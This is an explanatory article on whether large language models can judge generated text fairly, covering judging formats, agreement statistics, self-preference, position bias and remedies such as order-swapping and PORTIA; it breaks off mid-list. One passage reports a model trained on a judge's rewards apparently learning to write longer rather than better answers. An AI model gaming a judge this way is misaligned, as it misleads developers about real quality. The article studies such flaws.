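# Can large language models judge generated text fairly on their own, and what support do they need?

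## What does it mean for a language model to judge text fairly?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses text, usually text another model wrote. It may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or check an answer against a list of criteria. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge". Since 2023 it has replaced word-matching formulas and paid human raters for much of this work, and AI developers now rely on it to compare models and to decide what a model should learn next.

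### From prompt to verdict

An ordinary language model can judge text without special machinery. The user gives it a prompt containing the original question, the text to assess and some instructions, and the model continues the prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as it would for any other request. The continuation contains the verdict. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write this process as E ← P(x ⊕ C) in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Here x is the text under assessment, C is the surrounding context (instructions, examples, earlier conversation), ⊕ joins the two, P is the model's probability distribution over continuations, and E is the resulting evaluation. Because the evaluation depends on both x and C, anything in the prompt can change the verdict, including things nobody meant as evidence, such as which answer comes first.

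A program then has to find the verdict in the output. "Response 1 is better" and "The better one is response 1" mean the same thing, but a simple pattern search may catch only one of them, so most prompts specify the format of the reply. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for step-by-step reasoning, then a line with a whole number from 1 to 10.

Suppose the question is why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Answer A is two plain sentences. It says that cold makes the starch in the crumb recrystallise sooner, and it recommends keeping bread at room temperature or freezing it. Answer B is four times as long, with a heading and bullet points. It also recommends room temperature, but it attributes the staling to dry fridge air pulling water out of the loaf. A is right about the cause, since bread goes stale in the fridge even inside a sealed bag.

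In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers in one prompt and outputs "A", "B" or "tie". In direct scoring, it sees each answer in a separate prompt and gives it a number on a fixed scale, such as 8 for A and 6 for B. With a rubric, the judge decides yes or no for each criterion on a list. Here the criteria might be that the answer names the change in the starch, recommends room temperature or freezing, and makes no false claim about the cause. A meets all three and B meets one. Some rubrics also have negative criteria, which subtract points from an answer that meets them.

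The choice of format can change the result a good deal. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers used both pairwise comparison and rubric scores to assess answers to 30 legal tasks, prepared at three intended levels of quality. The ranking from pairwise comparisons had a mean correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rubric scores, and LLM judges showed the same pattern. However, *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) got better results from ChatGPT with a score from 0 to 100 than with direct comparison, apparently because ChatGPT rated most of the texts poor and could not tell which of two poor texts was better. That was an early model, so the newer result probably deserves more weight, though its researchers themselves set the order counted as correct.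 One drawback of pairwise comparison is that judges favour their own text more strongly in it than in the other two formats, as *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found.

### What LLM judges replaced

BLEU, a metric for translations, and ROUGE, a metric for summaries, measure how many words and phrases a generated text shares with a reference, a text that counts as correct. They are fast and repeatable, but they miss meaning. If the reference is "Never put the loaf in the fridge", then "Always put the loaf in the fridge" shares six of its seven words, while "Keep bread at room temperature" shares none. Learned metrics such as BERTScore reduce this problem by comparing the numerical representations that a neural network gives to words, so that "loaf" and "bread" count as close. But BERTScore in its usual form still needs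 a reference. References are expensive, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) point out in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, and one per question is often too few because the same information can be expressed equally well in many ways.

Human raters can handle all of that, but few teams can repeat the work each time they change a model. For *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) collected 5,982 expert annotations to label 1,994 answers. The annotators first completed a training phase and a 350-task pilot in which they had to reach 80% accuracy.

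Chen and colleagues took machine-written summaries of 20 news articles and measured how well automatic scores correlated with human ratings of coherence. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, reached 0.22, BERTScore 0.29, and ChatGPT, without a reference summary, 0.52. On fluency, ChatGPT reached only 0.19, below an older learned metric. The sample is small and 0.52 is a modest correlation, but it was higher than the simpler metrics reached, and the same model could assess a story or a dialogue with a change of prompt. These advantages were enough for LLM judges to spread without proof that they were fair.

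### Where the verdicts go

Many benchmarks now depend on LLM judges. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, too many for physicians to check by hand for every new model. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifts HealthBench scores by up to 10 points, which could reorder the leading models and mislead anyone who uses the ranking to choose a model. Benchmark scores can also be distorted more crudely. In an experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, several LLM judges gave high marks to a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question.

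Fair judging matters more in training, because the verdict shapes the next model. In one baseline from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's model o3-mini rates each response on a fixed scale, a linear formula turns the rating into a reward, and training pushes the model towards responses with higher rewards. After this training, the win rate of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 30.0% to 42.2% on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Its length-controlled win rate, which removes the advantage of longer answers, fell from 28.2% to 26.9%. This is one small model and one judge, but the most likely explanation is that the model learned to write longer answers rather than better ones.

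### Three meanings of "fair"

Papers on LLM judges use "bias", "reliability" and "fairness" rather loosely, and at least three separate requirements sit under those words.

One meaning of fairness is invariance, which requires the verdict to stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the answers, the formatting or the name of the model that wrote them. In a 2023 experiment, moving an answer to the other position was enough to reverse many verdicts. An advantage of testing invariance is that it requires no human labels, only two versions of the same prompt. Someone still has to decide what is irrelevant, which is difficult for length because extra words may be padding or useful detail. A researcher who pads an answer to test the judge may also make it less fluent.

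A fair judge's errors should also fall evenly, not mostly on people who write in a particular dialect or on a rival company's models. Testing this requires knowing the right verdict, so Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, such as an instruction to use no commas. They counted how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which concerns models that decide court cases rather than grade text, distinguishes inconsistency from bias. A model that gives different sentences to similar offenders is inconsistent, but it is biased only if the differences lean in one direction. It may also be more accurate for one group than for another.

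Researchers test agreement with people more often than any other requirement, but people disagree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, cites a judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%. Human raters may also share the judge's faults.

A judge can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, a judge might mark 200 short exam answers as pass or fail, half written by native English speakers and half by people who learned English later. Changing the fonts and headings never changes its verdicts, so it is invariant to formatting. It agrees with the human examiners on 180 answers, or 90%. But in 18 of its 20 mistakes, it failed a good answer by a non-native speaker. Its error rate is 18% for non-native speakers and 2% for native speakers, and neither the formatting test nor the overall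 agreement rate would reveal this difference.

On the bread question, a judge can also agree with people but fail on invariance. If most human raters like Answer B because it looks thorough, a judge that picks B agrees with them, but it may switch to A when the heading and bullet points are removed. Invariance isn't enough either, since a judge that gives every answer a 7 is invariant but can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

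### What "alone" means

A judge works alone, or unaided, when it receives only the question, the text and instructions. Each kind of support adds something to that:

- Repeated and swapped judging runs the same model several times on the same case, often with the answers in a different order, and combines the verdicts.
- A reference answer in the prompt gives the judge something to compare the text with.
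- A trained judge is a model whose weights developers have tuned on examples of judgements.
- A small scoring model outputs a number with no written reasoning, as the translation metric COMET-QE does after training on human scores.
- Correction from human ratings uses people's verdicts on a sample to estimate how far the judge is off, and adjusts its other verdicts accordingly.
- A panel combines the verdicts of several models, by vote or by average.

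A rubric criterion can be a general instruction, such as "Is the answer accurate?", or it can give away the correct answer, as "Names the change in the starch" does. A judge with the second kind of criterion in its prompt has something close to a reference.

In practice, most judges get little help beyond their prompt. In the healthcare review, 132 of the 134 studies relied on prompt design. Eighteen combined several judgements, 10 trained the judge, 10 had several models interact, 8 corrected for known biases, 6 supplied retrieved documents and 5 trained a small judge to imitate a larger one. These last six counts add up to 57, so at least 77 studies used none of those methods.

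### Agreement beyond chance: Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement flatters a judge whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 200 answers, and each finds 180 acceptable and 20 unacceptable:

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Person: acceptable | 165 | 15 |
| Person: unacceptable | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%. But two raters who each accepted 90% of the answers at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

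κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To get Pₑ, we multiply the two raters' rates of using each verdict and add the products. Here κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This low figure is consistent with the table, where the judge rejected only 5 of the 20 answers that the person rejected. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the person 90% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

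Kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are conventionally called moderate agreement, and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. The human annotators in *Judge's Verdict* averaged a kappa of 0.80 with one another. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on the work of AI agents that call software tools, six LLM judges without access to the correct answers agreed with each other 92.6% of the time, but the mean kappa was only 0.559. Kappa can also reveal a fault that doesn't show up in correlation. In an example from Han and colleagues, a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low could have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores but a kappa of 0.45.

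*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa has its own weakness when one verdict is very rare. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a judge that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 40 harmless answers has a kappa of about 0.29. That sounds poor, even though the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and clears 96% of the harmless ones. When the right verdicts are known, the average of those two rates is a better measure than kappa.

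### Two senses of calibration

In the narrow sense, a judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the verdicts to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*). Judges tend to be overconfident. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 350 difficult pairs, each with one objectively correct answer. GPT-4o chose correctly in 49.7% of cases, and its stated confidence was off by 39 percentage points on average. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, chose correctly in 77.4% of cases and was off by 12 points. This gap matters to anyone who wants to accept confident verdicts automatically and send doubtful ones to a person.

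Much of the literature uses "calibration" more broadly, for any procedure that removes a predictable bias or steadies the scores. In this sense, a researcher calibrates a judge by showing it the two answers in both orders and averaging the results. A judge can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. It can still be far too confident after the answer orders are balanced. A judge that is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated in the narrow sense, even if nearly all its mistakes favour the longer answer. Rescaling the confidence doesn't correct that bias, since Afrin and Shihab prove that a strictly increasing adjustment doesn't change the judge's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

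## How closely do unaided judges agree with people?

The case for letting a language model judge alone rests mostly on how often it agrees with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made that case famous with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from roleplay to maths. The researchers collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs, with the experts casting about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 had a little support, because it saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

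On the opening questions, GPT-4 and a randomly chosen expert agreed on 85% of the votes in which both picked a winner. Two experts agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When experts disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong LLM judge matches human preferences about as well as people match each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) still puts well-prompted judges "at or above the inter-annotator agreement ceiling" in subjective domains.

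Newer models agree with people even more closely on some tasks. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests how reliably AI agents follow written specifications, GPT-5.5 matched the human verdict on about 96% of 941 rubric decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses. Across the medical studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, the median agreement with experts was 83% and the median kappa was 0.78. The highest of these figures come from narrow questions, such as whether an agent completed a step, which depend little on taste and for which a detailed rubric may supply part of the answer.

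### How high is the human bar?

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other without giving better verdicts. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three experts who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three experts, or 67%, although its verdict is no better than that of those two.

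Comparing everyone with the majority vote removes much of this advantage. Without ties, a single expert agreed with the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 85%. With ties, the expert scored 81% and GPT-4 67%. These figures probably overstate the experts' agreement, because the expert's own vote seems to count towards the majority, but they no longer support the claim that GPT-4 had reached the human level. The headline 85% also excludes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and an expert, because both picked a winner in only 859 of 1,343.

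Several newer studies report both kinds of agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) covers undesirable behaviour in chatbots, *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) covers answers to medical questions, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) covers research ideas.

| Study | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | agreement, no ties | 85% | 81% |
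| *EUDAIMONIA* | kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* | kappa | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | exact agreement | 64–65% | 44% |

The judges have their biggest leads where people agree least. The Redpine researchers describe their result as alignment with a noisy panel, "not superiority to it". On research ideas, most disagreements involved a tie on one side, and two people directly contradicted each other in only about 10% of cases. These results show that a good judge can be as useful as one more human rater, but not that it is more accurate than people.

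### Judges that had the answer in front of them

*Judge's Verdict*, the 2025 study whose human annotators averaged a kappa of 0.80, seems to offer much broader support. Han and colleagues first tested whether the scores of 54 judges correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average human score, and 36 judges passed. They then grouped each judge with the three human annotators and calculated kappa for every pair. They called a judge human-like if its average kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average, and 23 judges met this standard. Another four agreed with the annotators even more than the annotators agreed with each other, so 27 judges, half of those tested, reached the top tier.

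However, every judge in this experiment, like the human annotators, was asked how well a response matched a reference answer already known to be correct. The result is therefore not evidence about unaided judges, who must work out a correct answer themselves.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges without reference answers. Each used a general rubric to score 300 short answers written by a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Nine people scored the same answers from 0 to 100. LLaMA's scores had a correlation of 0.275 with the average human score, and Qwen's had 0.340. On average, LLaMA scored the answers 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen 10 points higher. In *Judge's Verdict*, a slightly newer LLaMA of the same size reached a correlation of 0.80 when given a reference answer.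 The questions and answers were also different, so the reference can't account for the whole gap.

Tiwari's study is small, and a well-funded team would choose neither judge today. The nine raters' average correlation of 0.967 is also surprisingly high for a task that included writing quality. Still, the study is a clear example of judges that look dependable when checked only for consistency with their own scores. LLaMA gave 97.3% of the answers exactly the same score three times in a row, and Qwen did so for 92.3%.

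### Recent judges on everyday questions

A harder test for current models comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges 4,000 of these contests between nine systems, showing each pair of answers in both orders. In every contest, the voter had picked a winner. The judges' kappa with the voters ranged from 0.05 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a median of 0.22.

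These scores slightly understate the judges' agreement with voters. The researchers left out all the contests that voters called a tie but still let the judges declare one, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. If we set the judges' ties aside and assume that each side won about half the votes, a kappa of 0.30 works out to roughly 70% agreement, and 0.05 to roughly 54%. In 2023, GPT-4 and Arena voters agreed on 87% of the contests in which both picked a winner.

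Agreement has probably fallen because the answers have become harder to tell apart, not because judges have become so much worse. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with experts rose from 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Their Arena sample included early open models such as Dolly-12B, whereas Han and Kim's systems were all capable models from 2025. An agreement rate measured on easy pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will do on close ones. Developers who compare two versions of the same model mostly have close pairs.

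There are other reasons to be cautious about the low figures. Each contest has only one user's vote, and that user may have been careless. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ran with little. These two larger Claude models also agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku 4.5 did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this.

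### When judges agree with each other

Without human labels, a second judge can't confirm that the first is measuring quality, because the two may agree for another reason, such as both giving higher scores to a confident tone. Tiwari's two judges had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, well above the correlation of either with people. This shows that they were responding to some of the same things in the text, but not whether those things were quality.

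Stronger models also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict 82% of the time, but each matched people in only about 64% of cases. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, five judges from different companies agreed closely with one another, but none of the eight judges tested matched the human verdict in much more than half of cases. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges assessed 1,460 contests. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

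Three of Han and Kim's judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the contests where each picked a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened in 3.5%. A shared bias could explain the difference, but so could voters picking the worse answer, since every competent judge would then disagree with them. Voters' mistakes probably account for a good part of it. When the researchers pooled the votes for each pair of systems, which averages out careless voting, the three judges had only one wrong conclusion in common out of 23.

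### Why a judge can agree with people and still be unfair

Part of a high agreement rate may be chance. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow complicated instructions, pairs of judges agreed on 93% to 95% of items. But about 90% of the items passed, which makes chance agreement likely, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement but doesn't show whether a judge errs toward passing or failing items. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had almost the same kappa with legal experts, 0.726 and 0.715. But Gemini wrongly failed more than three items for each one it wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. The benchmark gives credit only to answers that pass every item in the rubric, so if a judge wrongly fails 5% of good items, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer with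 ten items has only a 60% chance of passing (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Overall agreement can also hide large differences between types of text or between criteria. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares professional and machine-written situation reports on humanitarian emergencies. GPT-6 Luna's kappa with a human annotator was 0.762 on the professional reports and 0.470 on the machine-written ones. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests three judges on chatbot replies to people with signs of psychosis. The judges' majority vote had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

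Many developers only want to know which system is better, and a poor judge may be enough for that. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions against reference answers. Some judges agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but still gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. Yet Mistral 7B, a small model with mediocre agreement, ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A program that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer reached 0.99.

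A little algebra shows why this works, and when it stops working. Suppose that a judge passes a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. A system that is correct on a share a of questions will then receive an average score of

score = f + (t − f) × a

As long as t is greater than f, a better system gets a higher score, even if the judge makes many mistakes. Suppose System A answers 80% of questions correctly and System B answers 75% correctly. A judge with t = 0.7 and f = 0.3 misjudges 30% of answers, but it still ranks the systems correctly, scoring A at 62% and B at 60%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to two, so the developer needs more questions to be sure of it.

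This depends on t and f being the same for both systems. Now suppose that a much more accurate judge passes 96% of correct answers from either system and 5% of A's wrong answers. B's wrong answers are unusually persuasive, and the judge passes 40% of them. With 1,000 answers from each system, the results are:

| | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 768 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 77.8% |
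| System B | 720 of 750 | 100 of 250 | 82.0% |

This judge judges 91% of the answers correctly but still ranks the worse system first. A judge that gets 30% wrong can therefore produce a fairer ranking if its errors are spread evenly across the systems.

Real judges make lopsided errors of this kind. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), LLM judges assessed search systems, some of which used an LLM to order their results. The judges ranked all the LLM-based systems above a group of systems that human labels had ranked higher, completely reversing the order of the two groups. In Han and Kim's study, voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, but the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges ranked it fourth. Nine systems form 36 pairs, of which the best judges ordered two differently from the voters and GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently.

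A judge's errors can favour a style of writing as well as a particular system. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, asked models to say what speakers in an interview meant. When someone exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the speaker was astonished. Human raters gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't said so explicitly. Claude gave full marks to other interpretations that stayed close to the topic but people found weak.

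### Are people the right standard?

All of these comparisons treat the human verdict as correct. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that human raters disagree with each other, miss subtle errors in long answers and favour answers that fit their own false beliefs. They propose a method called SAGE, which tests judges without human labels. The judge sees six answers to each of 650 questions and compares every pair in both orders. SAGE then measures how often the verdict changes with the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge's preferences to form a consistent ranking. The second measure detects errors because a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must be wrong about at least one pair.

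Feng and colleagues then tested 20 graduate-level annotators on 50 of the questions. The human verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of varied ability, and for 33.2% when they all came from the same model. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent for only 7.2% and 25.0%, respectively, which suggests that human verdicts are a poor standard for evaluating LLM judges.

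But the comparison is uneven. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different annotators so that no one would remember their earlier choice. The human figure therefore includes ordinary disagreement between two people, while the model was compared only with itself. Model judges can also disagree more with each other than with themselves. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 86% of the time but with other judges only 76% of the time.

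Consistency is also a weak substitute for accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer answer would score perfectly on both SAGE measures. Feng and colleagues accept that their second measure gives only a minimum number of errors. To show that SAGE tracks accuracy, they compared it with two benchmarks that have labelled answers and found high correlations, from 0.79 to 0.89. SAGE's credibility therefore depends partly on the kind of labels it was meant to replace.

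Disagreement among raters is a reason to collect more labels per item, at least when it comes from inattention or error. In the interview study, single human ratings had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55, but the average of three ratings reached 0.74 to 0.78. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. To address shared bias, researchers need questions whose answers they can check independently, or raters with more expertise.

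Agreement with people is also a poor guide when an item has more than one reasonable verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a forced choice between "toxic" and "not toxic" hides this. Suppose that 60% of raters think either label is defensible for a comment, and 40% think only "not toxic" is. If the raters who accept both labels pick "toxic" nine times out of ten, "toxic" gets 54% of the votes and becomes the official label. If they pick it one time in ten, it gets 6%. The raters hold the same views in both cases, but a judge that answers "not toxic" is marked wrong in the first and right in the second.

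Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for this ambiguity. They recommend letting both the raters and the judge mark every label they consider reasonable. This keeps people as the standard without penalising a judge for choosing one of two defensible answers.

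## Does the order of the answers change the verdict?

A judge that compares two answers must read one first. To test whether the order matters, researchers run the comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and check whether the same answer wins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-4 and ChatGPT in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. Their paper, originally posted in 2023, was the first to raise the question and to propose remedies.

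### Eighty questions in both orders

Wang and colleagues took 80 questions from the Vicuna benchmark, a set of open-ended questions in nine categories. They compared the answers of Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, with those of ChatGPT and of Alpaca-13B, a weaker open model. The judge saw both answers, scored each from 1 to 10, and then explained its scores. The researchers measured how often the verdict changed with the order:

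conflict rate = (1/N) × Σ I(V₁₂ ≠ V₂₁)

N is the number of questions. V₁₂ is the verdict (win, tie or loss for Vicuna) when Vicuna's answer comes first, and V₂₁ is the verdict when it comes second. I equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when first | Vicuna wins when second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
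| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. When ChatGPT judged Vicuna's answers against its own on 80 questions, Vicuna won 66 with its answers placed second but only two with them placed first. Anyone who wanted to promote Vicuna could have reported only the 66 wins.

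A judge that changes its verdict when the answers are swapped isn't always biased towards one position. GPT-4 changed its verdict on four of the questions comparing Vicuna with Alpaca, but the changes cancelled out, and Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in both orders. Shi, Ma and Vosoughi's *Judging the Judges* (2024), a different paper from the trivia study of the same name, therefore used two measures. As Gu and colleagues explain, "position consistency" is how often the judge picks the same answer after a swap, and "preference fairness" is how far its choices lean towards one position. The study, which eventually covered 15 judges and more than 150,000 comparisons, found that position bias is a stable trait that differs from model to model and is strongest when the two answers are close in quality.

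Wang and colleagues had also found that order matters more when the two answers' scores are close. GPT-4's verdict often depended on the order when its scores for the answers were no more than one point apart, but it was fairly stable when the gap was three points or more.

Telling the judge to ignore the order may not help. The prompt in this experiment already did so, though the test was imperfect because the instruction was attached to the explanation, which the judge wrote after the scores. In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) told six judges more directly to disregard position, length and the labels on the answers. They then measured how well each judge's verdicts agreed when the answers and labels changed places. Averaged over three benchmarks, kappa fell with this instruction for five of the six judges, and for Qwen-14B it fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

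### Three remedies

Wang and colleagues' first remedy is to prompt the judge to write its explanation, which they call evidence, before its scores, because an explanation written afterward can't have influenced them. The judge does this k times with some randomness in its output, which gives k scores for each answer. In the main experiment, k was 3.

This step alone cut ChatGPT's conflict rate on the Vicuna and ChatGPT pairs from 82.5% to 35.0%. When the judge named the better answer instead of scoring both, the rate fell only from 50.0% to 42.5%. Written reasoning may not always help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared judges with and without it on two benchmarks, using the squared difference between the judgements in the two orders, which gives extra weight to large differences. Leaving out the reasoning always reduced the squared difference,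 even when it increased the average difference.

The second remedy is to run all k evaluations in both orders and average the scores:

C(r) = (1/2k) × Σ (Sᵢ(r) + S′ᵢ(r)), summed over i = 1 to k

Here r is one of the answers, Sᵢ(r) is its score in run i when it comes first, and S′ᵢ(r) is its score when it comes second. The answer with the higher average wins.

Suppose the judge scores the two answers about bread once in each order, and each answer's two scores are averaged. If the judge gives 9 to whichever answer comes first and 7 to the other, both answers average (9 + 7) / 2 = 8, and the result is a tie. If it instead rates Answer A 8 and Answer B 7 but adds a point for coming first, the scores are 9 for A and 7 for B when A is first, and 8 for each when B is first. The averages are then 8.5 for A and 7.5 for B. The extra point raises both averages by the same amount, so A keeps its one-point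 lead.

The third remedy sends the most doubtful cases to people. The 2k runs for a question give 2k verdicts, each a win, a tie or a loss for the first model. The researchers measure how mixed these verdicts are with their entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over win, tie and lose

p(v) is the share of the 2k verdicts that equal v. With k = 3 there are six verdicts. Six wins give an entropy of 0, five wins and one loss give 0.45, and three wins and three losses give 0.69, using natural logarithms. People then judge the questions with the highest entropy, and their majority verdict replaces the model's. For the same number of human verdicts, this choice led to higher accuracy than picking questions at random. It also did better than the entropy of six verdicts that all came from one order. But it can't find a mistake that the judge makes every time, because six identical wrong verdicts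 have an entropy of 0.

To test the remedies, three people judged the Vicuna and ChatGPT answers to all 80 questions, and their majority verdict was treated as correct. The costs below are for all 80 questions.

| Method | GPT-4: accuracy | kappa | cost | ChatGPT: accuracy | kappa | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.7% | 0.24 | $2.00 | 44.4% | 0.06 | $0.10 |
| Evidence first, 1 run | 56.5% | 0.29 | $2.00 | 52.6% | 0.23 | $0.10 |
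| Evidence first, 3 runs | 58.7% | 0.30 | $3.19 | 53.2% | 0.24 | $0.17 |
| Evidence first, 6 runs | 60.9% | 0.33 | $4.98 | 55.6% | 0.27 | $0.28 |
| Evidence first, 3 runs in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | $6.38 | 58.8% | 0.31 | $0.34 |
| The same, with people judging 20% | 73.8% | 0.56 | $23.10 | 71.3% | 0.52 | $18.30 |
| One human annotator, on average | 71.7% | 0.54 | $30.00 | 71.7% | 0.54 | $30.00 |

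Balancing the order accounts for only a small part of the improvement. GPT-4 reached 60.9% with six runs in a single random order and 62.5% with three runs in each order, a difference of little more than one of the 80 questions. Most of the gain before human input was added came from asking for the evidence first and repeating the judgement.

Humans gave 16 of the 80 verdicts in the row for the last step, so that row does not show that a judge can reach human level with a fifth of the human work. Those 16 appear to be the same majority verdicts that served as the answer key, which would make them correct by definition. GPT-4's total of 73.8% is 59 correct verdicts out of 80. If 16 of those were the human ones, GPT-4 itself was right on 43 of the other 64 questions, or 67%, and these were the questions on which its verdicts varied least.

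The human figures are also unreliable. The three annotators co-wrote the paper, and each one's vote counted towards the majority that measured their accuracy. Even so, they averaged only 71.7%, so the majority verdict is uncertain for many questions. The toolkit that Wang and colleagues released runs the first two remedies and includes the human verdicts, so other researchers can check them.

### Interleaving the answers

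Direct scoring avoids order effects between answers because the judge sees only one answer at a time. For pairwise comparison, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Split and Merge*, tried to make it less clear which answer comes first. Their system, PORTIA, cuts both answers into pieces and alternates them in the prompt:

1. PORTIA marks the places where it can cut each answer. In ordinary text these are the ends of sentences, and in code they are points that a parser identifies as safe.
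2. It cuts each answer into k pieces of roughly equal length and merges them, so that with k = 3 the judge reads A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3. It then asks for a second verdict with B's piece first in each pair. If the two verdicts match, PORTIA accepts them.
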